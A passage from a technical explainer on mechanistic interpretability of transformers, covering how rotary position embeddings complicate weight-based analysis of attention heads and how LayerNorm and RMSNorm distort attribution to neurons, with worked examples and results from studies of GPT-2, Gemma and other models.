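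The comparison with causal models is indirect because Lequeu and colleagues did not train a causal version of the same RoPE model, and because their linear probes could miss information that the nonlinear probes of Haviv and colleagues would find.

The sharp fall in the last layer of the absolute-embedding model has a separate cause. (The table in *Give it Space!* gives 0.24 for this layer, but the text gives 0.34.) Lequeu and colleagues also built an encoder that keeps position and meaning in separate parts of the stream. When they trained it to predict words from both parts, positional information declined markedly in the sixth and last layer. A version trained to predict words from the meaning part alone gave similar probe results in the first five layers but showed no such decline in the sixth. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that the word-prediction task contributes to the loss of positional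 information in the last layer.

The encoders did retain information about how far each token was through its sentence or line. When Lequeu and colleagues probed for this, the RoPE model reached an R² of about 0.7 in layers 2 to 5, close to the model with absolute embeddings. In the encoder with separate parts, this information lay entirely in the part for meaning. A neuron in a RoPE encoder that seems to respond to position may therefore be tracking punctuation and sentence structure. A researcher can check this by moving a sentence to a different place in the document.

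## How rotary embeddings change the analysis of attention heads

A feed-forward neuron receives information about other tokens only through attention heads. RoPE changes what a researcher can conclude from W_Q and W_K about where a head attends, but it does not affect what the head copies from a token.

### One matrix for all pairs of positions

Without RoPE, the attention score between positions i and j is

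qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ,  where M = W_Qᵀ W_K

This ignores normalisation and the division by the square root of the head's dimension. The matrix M is the same for every pair of positions. Multiplying it by the token embeddings on both sides gives a table of how strongly each token in the vocabulary attends to every other.

In the first layer of a model with learned absolute position embeddings, each stream vector is a token embedding t plus a position embedding p, so the score splits into four terms:

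xᵢᵀMxⱼ = tᵢᵀMtⱼ + tᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMtⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

The token-token term depends only on the two tokens, and the two mixed terms each depend on one token and one position. The position-position term, pᵢᵀMpⱼ, is the same for every text, so a researcher can calculate from the weights alone whether a first-layer head favours, for example, the previous position.

Later layers also read the outputs of earlier ones, so analysing the embeddings alone is no longer enough. Song and Zhong instead used their decomposition of the stream, which is based on averages, with the position part replacing p and the text-dependent remainder replacing t. In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the position-position part of the score was largest at the query's own position for over 80 per cent of query positions. Neighbouring positions also score highly because the position parts trace a smooth curve. Song and Zhong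 suggest that this explains why many heads attend locally. However, their test covers only one part of the score, and a peak at the query's own position does not identify a previous-token head.

Song and Zhong also looked at M directly and found that, in many GPT-2 heads, the large off-diagonal entries fell within about 20 directions that carry the position part, while the diagonal strengthened or weakened matches between tokens. If this separation were perfect, the mixed terms would vanish and one could study position and content independently. They present the separation as a heuristic.

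### A matrix for each distance

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates pair c at position i by the angle iθ_c. Since only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, substituting the weights gives

score(i, j) = (R(i)W_Q xᵢ) · (R(j)W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K xⱼ

Black and colleagues give the same formula for GPT-NeoX-20B. Writing r = i − j for the distance, the single matrix M becomes a family of matrices:

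M_r = W_Qᵀ R(−r) W_K

With rotary embeddings, an attention head has a separate query-key matrix M_d for each distance d between tokens, so a head in a model that reads 8,192 tokens has 8,192 of these matrices. The product W_QᵀW_K is M₀, the matrix for distance zero, and describes only how a token attends to itself.

These matrices are closely related. If a pair has query entries (q₁, q₂) and key entries (k₁, k₂), it adds the following to the score:

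cos(rθ)(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) + sin(rθ)(q₁k₂ − q₂k₁)

For a given query and key, the two bracketed numbers determine the pair's contribution at every distance. In the original design, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Implementations differ in which entries they pair up. The formulas usually pair neighbouring entries, but the code that accompanies one study of Google's Gemma models pairs each entry in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. Splitting a head's score by frequency correctly therefore requires knowing which pairing the implementation uses.

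For example, take a head with a single pair, and let W_Q and W_K be identity matrices, so that M₀ is also the identity. The query is (1, 0). The key is either (1, 0), the same as the query, or (0.54, 0.84), which is the query turned by 1 radian. The pair is either fast, turning by 1 radian per token, or slow, turning by 0.001 radians per token.

| Distance r | Fast pair, same direction | Fast pair, key turned by 1 radian | Slow pair, same direction |
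|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Judging by M₀, this head attends to tokens that match the query. The slow pair does this over hundreds of tokens, but with the fast pair a perfect match three tokens back gets a score of −0.99. Turning the key by 1 radian makes the fast pair give the previous token the highest score. The score is almost as high at a distance of 1,000, because 999 radians is very close to 159 full turns. Real heads add up many pairs that turn at different speeds, and these rarely peak together again at the same distance.

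Some models rotate only part of each query and key. GPT-NeoX-20B applies RoPE to the first 25 per cent of the dimensions, which Black and colleagues chose after early experiments as the best balance between performance and computational efficiency. Each head has 96 dimensions, so 24 rotate, in 12 pairs, and 72 do not. The attention score is the sum of a part from the rotated dimensions, which changes with the distance between tokens, and a part from the other dimensions, which uses one fixed matrix. Researchers can analyse the fixed-matrix part as they would in a model without RoPE.

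### Why attention need not fade with distance

Jianlin Su and colleagues, who invented RoPE, argued that it makes attention weaken as tokens get further apart. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues point out that this argument assumes queries and keys already point in the same direction. If they don't, the rotation can align them. The paper proves that for any non-zero query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance. It also shows that when queries and keys are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

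Trained queries and keys are not random, so the second result shows only that the rotation has no built-in preference for nearby tokens. A head can still learn one. ALiBi does have a built-in preference, because its distance penalty applies whatever the query and key contain.

### Fast and slow rotations in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues then examined how Gemma 7B uses the different speeds. The model has 16 heads per layer and 128 pairs per head. They ran ten Shakespeare quotations through it and measured the average length of each pair's query and key parts. The product of the two lengths is the most a pair can add to the score.

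The slowest pairs had by far the greatest lengths in every layer, while the fast pairs were noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. The results changed little when the prompt was in another language, computer code or arithmetic. Slow pairs also had greater lengths in Llama 3.1 8B. But length gives only an upper limit on a pair's influence. If a pair adds the same large amount to every token's score, the attention weights stay the same because the softmax cancels it.

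Two heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B stood out for their use of fast-rotating pairs of dimensions. One had a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends to itself, and the other was a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues show how RoPE can produce both. If every query and key is the same vector, their dot product is largest at distance 0. If every key is instead that vector rotated by one step, the dot product is largest at distance 1. Lengthening the vectors can make either pattern arbitrarily sharp. Fast pairs suit these patterns because a difference of one token changes their angle the most.

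Gemma's diagonal head fits this construction well. For six of the tokens in a short example, its scores reached 70 to 81 per cent of the maximum possible for queries and keys of their length. The previous-token head reached only 18 to 45 per cent. Barbero and colleagues expected this head to fall further below the maximum because it has to learn the one-step rotation, but the construction still describes it less closely than it describes the diagonal head.

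A NoPE head cannot produce either pattern by itself. If a text consists of a BOS token followed by the same word twice, the two copies have identical keys in the first layer, so the head gives them equal scores and neither can receive more than half of the attention. This proof does not extend to deeper layers, where the residual stream already contains positional information from earlier heads that can make the two copies distinguishable.

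Another Gemma head combines fast and slow rotation. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the BOS token. The fast pairs detect the position of the apostrophe. One slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, adds 24.9 to the BOS token's score and subtracts 85.5 from the scores of other tokens.

Those figures are for unrotated vectors, but the formula for a single pair extends them to any distance. At 8,000 tokens, near the limit of Gemma's context, the pair has rotated by a quarter turn and still adds about 21 for the BOS token. The contribution would turn negative at about 11,000 tokens. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues, who expect the mechanism to break down in long enough texts. They prove a general version for heads with a single frequency, showing that, given enough tokens, there is always some arrangement of them that misdirects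 the head.

### Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated

If slow pairs mainly carry content, rotating them should be unnecessary. To test this, Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. Setting p = 1 gives RoPE, and p = 0 gives NoPE. They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch for 10,000 steps on 8,192-token texts from either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text.

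| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| RoPE | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE with fastest quarter of pairs unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial RoPE, 75% | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| RoPE with base 500,000 (slower rotations) | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |

The version with p = 0.75 scored best on both datasets, but its lead over ordinary RoPE on FlanV2 is only 0.0007, and Barbero and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs. The results are better evidence that removing these rotations does no harm than that it helps. The change was not trivial, since the fastest pair they stopped rotating would otherwise have made more than one full turn over the length of a text.

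Barbero et al. lacked the resources to test p-RoPE on longer texts, where they expect it to help most. Llama 3 takes a related approach. It slows the rotations by raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000, because with the old base the slowest pair of dimensions would make about two full turns over its context of 128,000 tokens.

p-RoPE has the same advantage for interpretability as the partial embeddings in GPT-NeoX-20B, because the matrix for the unrotated pairs is the same at every relative position. The pairs that p-RoPE leaves unrotated are also the ones Gemma 7B seems to use for most of its matching by content.

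### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions of the two kinds of behaviour. A head acts positionally on a text if rearranging the vectors it reads at earlier positions leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its vector. It can do both only if it gives all the earlier positions equal scores. The paper also proves that a head that comes close to doing both must spread its attention almost evenly.

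These definitions describe how a head responds to given input vectors, whatever those vectors contain. A NoPE head is always symbolic in this sense, even if it attends to a token because earlier layers wrote the token's position into the residual stream.

Urrutia and colleagues measured the two behaviours in trained models using prompts with 256 pairs of names and colours, followed by a question about one person's colour. They divided the prompt into blocks, swapped two blocks at a time and checked whether the average attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the content (symbolic). In Gemma-2-2B, early heads were more positional and later ones more symbolic. When they scored each rotating pair of dimensions separately, slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models they tested gave similar results.

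The fastest pairs scored highly on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly even attention. This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma 7B builds previous-token heads from its fastest pairs, but the method of measurement may explain part of the difference. Averaging attention over blocks of about six tokens largely removes a pattern that repeats every six tokens. Urrutia and colleagues also measured attention only from the final token, so their scores provide little evidence about heads that link neighbouring tokens throughout a text.

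In small models with a single head, limiting which frequencies the head could use controlled its performance. In one task, the model had to output the symbol at a given position, and in another it had to find the item that matched a given symbol. A head with one slow frequency failed at the positional task, especially when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. A head with one fast frequency failed at the matching task, especially when the answer was near either end. A third task asked for the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which requires both content and position. No single frequency was enough, but a head with one unrotated pair of dimensions and one suitably slow rotating pair could solve it. In the large models, the link between frequency and behaviour remains a correlation.

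### Where diagonal attention patterns come from

A head that always attends a fixed number of tokens back produces a diagonal line in a plot of its attention weights. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For distances under 5, they found heads in all three models that give an average of at least 10 per cent of their attention to the token that distance back. When they replaced the texts with random tokens, most of these heads still gave that position at least half as much attention on average as before, and many gave it more.

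Content makes little difference because the queries and keys hardly vary. On average over these heads, a single direction accounted for more than 90 per cent of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both before rotation. The lack of variation matters most in the keys, because if all keys are equal, the scores for any given query depend only on distance. Differences between keys still affect the scores when only the queries are equal.

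Neither the residual stream vectors nor the weight matrices were this uniform on their own. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, these heads pick out a direction along which all token embeddings have a similar component. In Qwen 2.5, Cheng and colleagues attribute the uniformity to large bias vectors that the model adds to its queries and keys, although one sentence in their paper describes the biases as the smaller part of the sum.

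With nearly constant queries and keys, the score at distance r is approximately a sum of fixed waves:

score(r) ≈ Σ_c A_c cos(rθ_c + φ_c)

The strengths A_c and offsets φ_c are properties of the head and hardly depend on the text. The attention pattern peaks where the waves reinforce one another. To find out which waves matter, Cheng and colleagues stopped the rotation of six of Qwen's 64 pairs at a time, and of similar selections in the other models. Stopping the fast pairs weakened the diagonal patterns most, followed by the medium pairs and then the slow ones. This is stronger evidence than the lengths of the query and key parts because it measures the effect on attention directly.

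The wave formula partly replaces GPT-2's position-position term. A researcher can average a head's queries and keys over some texts and then use the formula to calculate the head's preferred distances. In Qwen 2.5, part of this calculation needs no texts, because the query and key biases add b_Q · R(−r)b_K to every score, and this term depends only on the weights and the distance. Averaging fails for heads whose keys vary with content, because their preferred distances can vary too.

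### Separating "what" from "where"

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026) regard this dependence of the preferred distance on content as a flaw in RoPE. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, they describe each pair by its length μ and its angle φ. The pair's contribution to the score is then

μ_q μ_k cos(rθ − (φ_k − φ_q))

A pair's contribution is largest at the distance r = (φ_k − φ_q)/θ. The angles φ_q and φ_k depend on the content of the query and key, so changing the content also changes this distance. Turning the key by 0.1 radians shifts it by 100 tokens in a pair that rotates by 0.001 radians per token, but by only a tenth of a token in the fastest pair, which rotates by 1 radian per token.

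Their alternative, PoPE, makes each entry of the query and key a separate rotating component. The entry's value determines only the length, through the function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. The angle depends on position and a learned constant δ_c:

score = Σ_c softplus(q_c) softplus(k_c) cos(rθ_c − δ_c)

Content can no longer change the preferred distance of a single component, but it can still change the relative strength of the components. If their constants differ, this can shift the preferred distance of the whole head.

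To compare the two encodings, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained small transformers to name the letter a given number of places to the left or right of a given letter in a string. The RoPE model averaged 11 per cent accuracy over three runs and the PoPE model 95 per cent. The difference was much smaller on web text, where PoPE reduced perplexity from 21.55 to 21.33 in models with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in models with 774 million. They did not train models as large as Gemma 7B.

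The 124-million-parameter PoPE model relied heavily on fast rotations in every layer but the first, while its RoPE counterpart concentrated on a few frequencies. This suggests that the preference for slow pairs in RoPE models comes partly from the encoding. However, the small RoPE model's use of frequencies also differed from Gemma 7B's.

PoPE would make each component's preferred distance easier to find, since one could read it directly from δ_c. But it would make attention scores harder to analyze, because it applies softplus to queries and keys before multiplying them. Even at a fixed distance, no matrix M_r gives the score from the stream vectors.

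### The induction circuit

These differences affect the whole induction circuit. When a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, this circuit raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues described how two heads in different layers do this. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about A into the residual stream at the position of B. At the second A, an induction head in the later layer attends to that position, because its stream contains the information that the previous token was A, and copies B.

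Let a be the embedding of token A, and let W_O and W_V belong to the previous-token head. That head writes W_O W_V a at the position of B. With W_Q and W_K from the induction head, the score between the second A and B then includes the term

aᵀ W_Qᵀ R(−r) W_K W_O W_V a

Without RoPE, there is no rotation R(−r), so one can calculate this term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary and check whether each token matches itself best. RoPE makes the result valid only for the chosen distance r between B and the second A. A useful induction head must work whether the repetition comes after ten tokens or a thousand, so it probably matches tokens mainly through slowly rotating or unrotated pairs of dimensions.

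In GPT-2, Song and Zhong found that the position-position part of the score accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens, while the parts that depend on content accounted for matching a token to its earlier copy and to the token after that copy. In a RoPE model, attention to the previous token can rely on fast pairs instead, as it does in the previous-token head in Gemma's first layer. A first-layer NoPE head cannot reliably single out the previous token, so in a NoPE model the circuit would have to start in a later layer, using positional information from earlier layers. All three models could therefore complete repeated sequences, but with different weights.

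Cheng and colleagues also proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer with RoPE can produce this arrangement, with a diagonal head in the first layer and a matching head in the second. The proof assumes that the fast rotations act on a component that all tokens share and the slow ones on content. It shows that this split is sufficient for training to produce the two heads, but does not establish that large models acquire their circuits in this way.

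### Which weight-based analyses still work

The table compares what a researcher can learn from the weights in the two designs, ignoring normalisation.

| Question | Learned absolute position embeddings | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| What does the head copy from a token? | W_O W_V | W_O W_V, unchanged |
| Which tokens attend to which? | One matrix, M | One matrix per distance, plus a fixed one for any unrotated dimensions |
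| Which positions does the head prefer? | Position-position term in the first layer; average activations in later layers | Average queries and keys, if the keys hardly vary; otherwise actual activations |
| Does a previous-token head feed an induction head? | One product of matrices | One product per distance |

The first row matters most for feed-forward neurons. If a neuron has reading weights w, a head that attends fully to token t in the first layer adds w · W_O W_V t to the neuron's pre-activation. This number is the same at every distance, so the tables of tokens that excite or inhibit a neuron through a given head remain valid. RoPE affects how much attention the token receives, which scales this contribution.

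A practical compromise for content matching is to calculate M_r at several distances and see whether it changes. If the slow pairs dominate, M_r will change little over short ranges, and M₀ is a fair approximation. For a head that uses fast pairs, M₀ can be wrong even for the previous token. M_r doesn't give the actual attention weight at any distance, because the softmax also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

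RoPE also complicates activation patching. If a researcher copies a key from one prompt to a different position in another, the result depends on whether they copy it before or after rotation. A key copied after rotation keeps the angle of its old position, so the head's attention score reflects the query's distance from that position. Researchers can avoid mistaking the effect of this distance for an effect of content by copying the key before rotation or by using prompts whose corresponding tokens have the same positions.

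## How normalisation rescales a neuron's input and distorts attribution

Normalisation keeps the vectors that each layer reads at a similar size, which stabilises training. It also makes every neuron's input depend on the size of the whole residual stream, so a researcher cannot work out the effect of an attention head or an earlier neuron from its output alone.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The two common kinds of normalisation apply these formulas to the stream vector x at each position:

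LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The gain γ and the bias β are trained vectors with one number per dimension. The other symbols are the mean μ of the entries of x, their standard deviation σ and their root mean square r:

σ = √(mean of (xᵢ − μ)² + ε),  r = √(mean of xᵢ² + ε)

The constant ε, about 0.00001, prevents division by zero, and the examples below omit it. RMSNorm needs less computation because it does not subtract the mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the speedup at 5 to 10 per cent, with no loss of model quality.

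### Folding normalisation into the weights

Most of these operations can move into the weights that follow them without changing the model's output, a step that researchers call folding. Take a neuron with reading weights w and bias b. Multiplying the stream by γ and then by w is the same as multiplying it by γ ⊙ w. The bias β always adds w · β to the pre-activation, so it can become part of the neuron's own bias. Subtracting the mean from the stream has the same effect as subtracting from γ ⊙ w its own mean. After folding, the neuron in a LayerNorm model computes

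pre-activation = (v · x)/σ + b′,  where v = γ ⊙ w − mean(γ ⊙ w) and b′ = b + w · β

In an RMSNorm model, v is simply γ ⊙ w, b′ equals b, and the divisor is r.

The neuron from the first worked example has w = (1, −1, 2) and b = −1. If its input passes through a LayerNorm with γ = (2, 1, 1) and β = (0, 1, 0), then γ ⊙ w = (2, −1, 2), which has mean 1, so v = (1, −2, 1), and b′ = b + w · β = −2. For the stream (4, 1, 1), v · x = 3 and σ ≈ 1.41, so the pre-activation is 3/1.41 − 2 ≈ 0.12. Applying LayerNorm first and then the original weights and bias gives the same number.

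Folding can change the connections that a researcher reads from the weights. If an earlier neuron has output weights (1, 1, 1), their dot product with w is 2, which suggests that the neuron excites the later one. Their dot product with v is 0, because LayerNorm removes any shift that affects all dimensions equally.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) treats LayerNorm and RMSNorm as equivalent after folding. This holds for a LayerNorm model if one also subtracts the mean from everything its layers write to the residual stream, because the stream then has a mean of zero and its standard deviation σ equals its root mean square r. In a model trained with RMSNorm, the stream can have a nonzero mean, which contributes to the scale r.

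The division by σ or r cannot be folded into fixed weights. Multiplying by a fixed matrix is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, but RMSNorm gives the same result for x and 2x. Batch normalisation, an older method common in image networks, can be folded in because it uses fixed averages after training.

### How an unrelated component changes a neuron's input

For example, in a two-dimensional stream with RMSNorm and gains of 1, a neuron that reads only the first coordinate has v = (1, 0). If the stream is (3, 4), its root mean square is √12.5 = 3.54, and the neuron receives 3/3.54 = 0.85. If an attention head then adds (0, 8), the stream becomes (3, 12), its root mean square rises to 8.75, and the neuron receives 3/8.75 = 0.34.

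The head wrote nothing in the direction the neuron reads, since the dot product of (0, 8) and (1, 0) is zero. It still reduced the neuron's input by 60 per cent. If the neuron had a bias of −0.5 and a ReLU, the head would have reduced its output to zero.

Every component that writes to the stream can therefore influence every neuron that reads it later, whatever their weights. The size of this influence varies a great deal. When a small vector c joins the stream x, the pre-activation in an RMSNorm model changes by approximately

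[v · c − (v · x)(x · c)/|x|²]/r

The term v · c is the direct contribution. The other term is the effect of the changed scale, which is largest when c points along the stream or against it. A vector at right angles to the stream also lengthens it, by 0.5 per cent if the vector is a tenth as long as the stream and by 41 per cent if it is equally long. Small outputs in unrelated directions therefore barely distort the simple sum, but large ones can distort it badly.

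A larger normalisation scale shrinks v · x by the same factor for every neuron that reads the residual stream at that point, so it weakens both excitation and inhibition.

### Treating the scale as a constant

The usual remedy is to run the model on a text, record the scale at each position and treat it as a constant s. The pre-activation is then a sum again, and a component that added c to the stream contributes (v · c)/s to it.

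These contributions add up exactly to the neuron's actual pre-activation on that text. But a component's contribution may not equal the change that removing it would cause, because removing it would also change the scale. The example above shows the difference. The table treats (3, 4) as one component's output and (0, 8) as another's.

| Component | Contribution with the scale held at 8.75 | Actual change caused by the component |
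|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (0, 8) | 0 | −0.51 |
| Sum | 0.34 | −0.16 |

The fixed-scale contributions sum to the neuron's input of 0.34, but the actual changes do not, because each depends on what else is in the stream. A researcher needs the middle column to divide up an activation and the right-hand column to find out what a component causes.

Direct logit attribution makes the same approximation at the output. It divides each component's output by the recorded scale of the final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a constant scale is also the most common choice in work that breaks models into sparse features. This includes attribution graphs, which map how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. With the scale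 fixed, the strength of a link from one feature to the next depends only on the first feature's activation and a dot product of weights. The RelP method of Arora and colleagues also treats the scale as constant.

Some researchers instead replace the scale with a single average for all texts and positions. This is a much stronger assumption than using recorded scales, which reproduce the model's original run exactly. When Heimersheim put average scales into every layer of GPT-2 Small at once, the model's loss, the usual measure of prediction error, stayed far above 20 or became undefined, compared with about 3 for the intact model.

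### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons act mostly through the quantity that these methods hold fixed. Researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights that hardly changed the relative scores of different tokens. This was puzzling because training usually penalises large weights (weight decay), so weights this large should serve some purpose. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how these neurons, called entropy neurons, work.

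In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns a stream vector with 768 entries into scores for 50,257 tokens. A singular value decomposition, which ranks directions in the stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, shows a sharp drop in amplification at about the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions have almost no effect on the scores, so they form an effective null space. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

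Writing there barely changes the scores before normalisation but makes the stream longer. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron doubles that number, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident, and the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, is higher.

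Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measuring the change in loss. They measured the neuron's total effect by letting the final scale change, and its direct effect by holding the scale at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. The neurons with the largest share of their output weights in the null space also had the largest share of their effect through the scale.

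The result for random neurons supports the fixed-scale approximation, at least for single neurons in the last layer. The entropy neurons are exceptions. Under the approximation, direct logit attribution would give them scores near zero, and their effect would be missed.

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons both in models that use LayerNorm (GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2) and in models that use RMSNorm (Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B). The mechanism requires only a final step that divides the residual stream by its size, and some directions in the stream that the unembedding ignores.

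They also examined repeated text, where induction heads make a model assign very high probability to the next token. Entropy neurons raised the entropy of these predictions, which limits the loss when the repetition breaks off. Token frequency neurons, a separate group, regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies.

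### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

One can also try to build a model that does not need the scale, rather than approximate it. Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 Small by replacing each σ with a constant and training the model further (fine-tuning) until it had adapted. The method relies on σ varying little between tokens. But σ is much larger at the first position and at the marker that separates texts, so Heimersheim gave these positions their own constant until late in the process.

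Removing every normalisation at once breaks the model, so Heimersheim removed them in sequence. GPT-2 Small has 25 normalisation steps: two in each of its 12 layers, before attention and before the feed-forward layer, and one before the unembedding. Heimersheim also split each step before attention into one for queries and keys and another for values, because the model was more sensitive to changes in the values. Heimersheim removed the feed-forward steps first, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the one before the unembedding. After most removals the loss jumped, sometimes to about 20, and recovered with further training. In a run that removed many steps at once, the loss never fully recovered.

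The best version needed about 1,200 training steps of roughly half a million tokens each. Its loss on OpenWebText was 3.000, against 2.966 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On the more varied Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that this difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, fell only from 30.0 to 29.5 per cent. However, random guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the test is a weak measure of a model this small.

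Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. They recalculated the average σ during training and fixed it only at the moment of removal, since it can drift. They also added an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = λ · mean of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the stream at each position before the final normalisation, σ̂ is its average over ordinary positions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without normalisation, a stream vector ten times longer than usual would enter the next layer at ten times the usual size and could destabilise training. The penalty trains the model to keep its vectors similar in length. An earlier version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models.

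For GPT-2 Small, the schedule removed the first normalisation at step 20 and the last at step 104, and training continued to step 300. The table gives the losses. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in the training data, OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Filtered Pile: control | Filtered Pile: no LayerNorm |
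|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

All four models without LayerNorm do better on OpenWebText than the originals, but only because they had extra training on that collection. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 on either collection. Longer training did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small, lasting benefit.

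GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a more serious weakness on the unfiltered Pile, where its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the difference in average loss. They contained combinations of tabs, form feeds or line breaks that were absent from the fine-tuning data. In the worst text, the loss on single tokens exceeded a million.

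Baroni and colleagues describe this as extreme overconfidence. The missing division probably explains why it is so extreme. A final LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, which limits the logits. Without it, a residual stream vector that grows extremely large produces extremely large logits. This difference between the two models would not show up in their average loss on familiar text.

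### Attribution in models without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues then used these models to measure how much error LayerNorm causes. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution with the head's true direct effect on the score of the correct next token. They computed the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. They averaged the absolute difference between the two over 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, then divided it by the average size of the true effect.

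| Model | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Control with extra training | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| No LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero follows from algebra, since both calculations reduce to multiplying the head's output by the same fixed matrix. The 49 per cent is the informative figure, because it shows that the standard estimate can be off by about half the typical effect. This is compatible with the finding that the scale hardly matters for random neurons, because a head can write a much larger vector than a single neuron, and because Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output entirely, whereas Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average.

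The error might also be smaller for the difference between two tokens' logits, a measure many studies use. A change of scale multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so part of the resulting error is an equal shift in every logit, which cancels when one is subtracted from another.

Attribution patching did not become more accurate. There was good reason to expect an improvement, because gradients handle normalisation badly. If a patch only lengthens or shortens the residual stream vector, RMSNorm cancels the change completely, and the gradient in that direction is zero. A large patch can replace the whole vector, and the gradient at the starting point then predicts the result poorly. Nanda had singled out LayerNorm as an especially difficult nonlinearity for the method.

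The test used 480 prompts in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to work poorly, and compared the attribution patching estimates with the results of activation patching. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates. The total error per layer rose by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

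They conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause most of the error. The candidates are the softmax in attention, the multiplication of queries by keys, and the neurons' activation functions. A single ReLU neuron can cause such an error without normalisation, as in the first worked example.

The negative result covers one small model, one task and patches of the whole residual stream. Patching a single head changes later attention patterns less, so the error could be smaller and normalisation could account for a larger share of it. Fine-tuning also changed the model's weights and might have made other parts of the computation less linear. The experiment shows that removing LayerNorm is not enough to make attribution patching reliable, but it does not measure how much error LayerNorm causes in the original model.

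### How well the altered model represents the original

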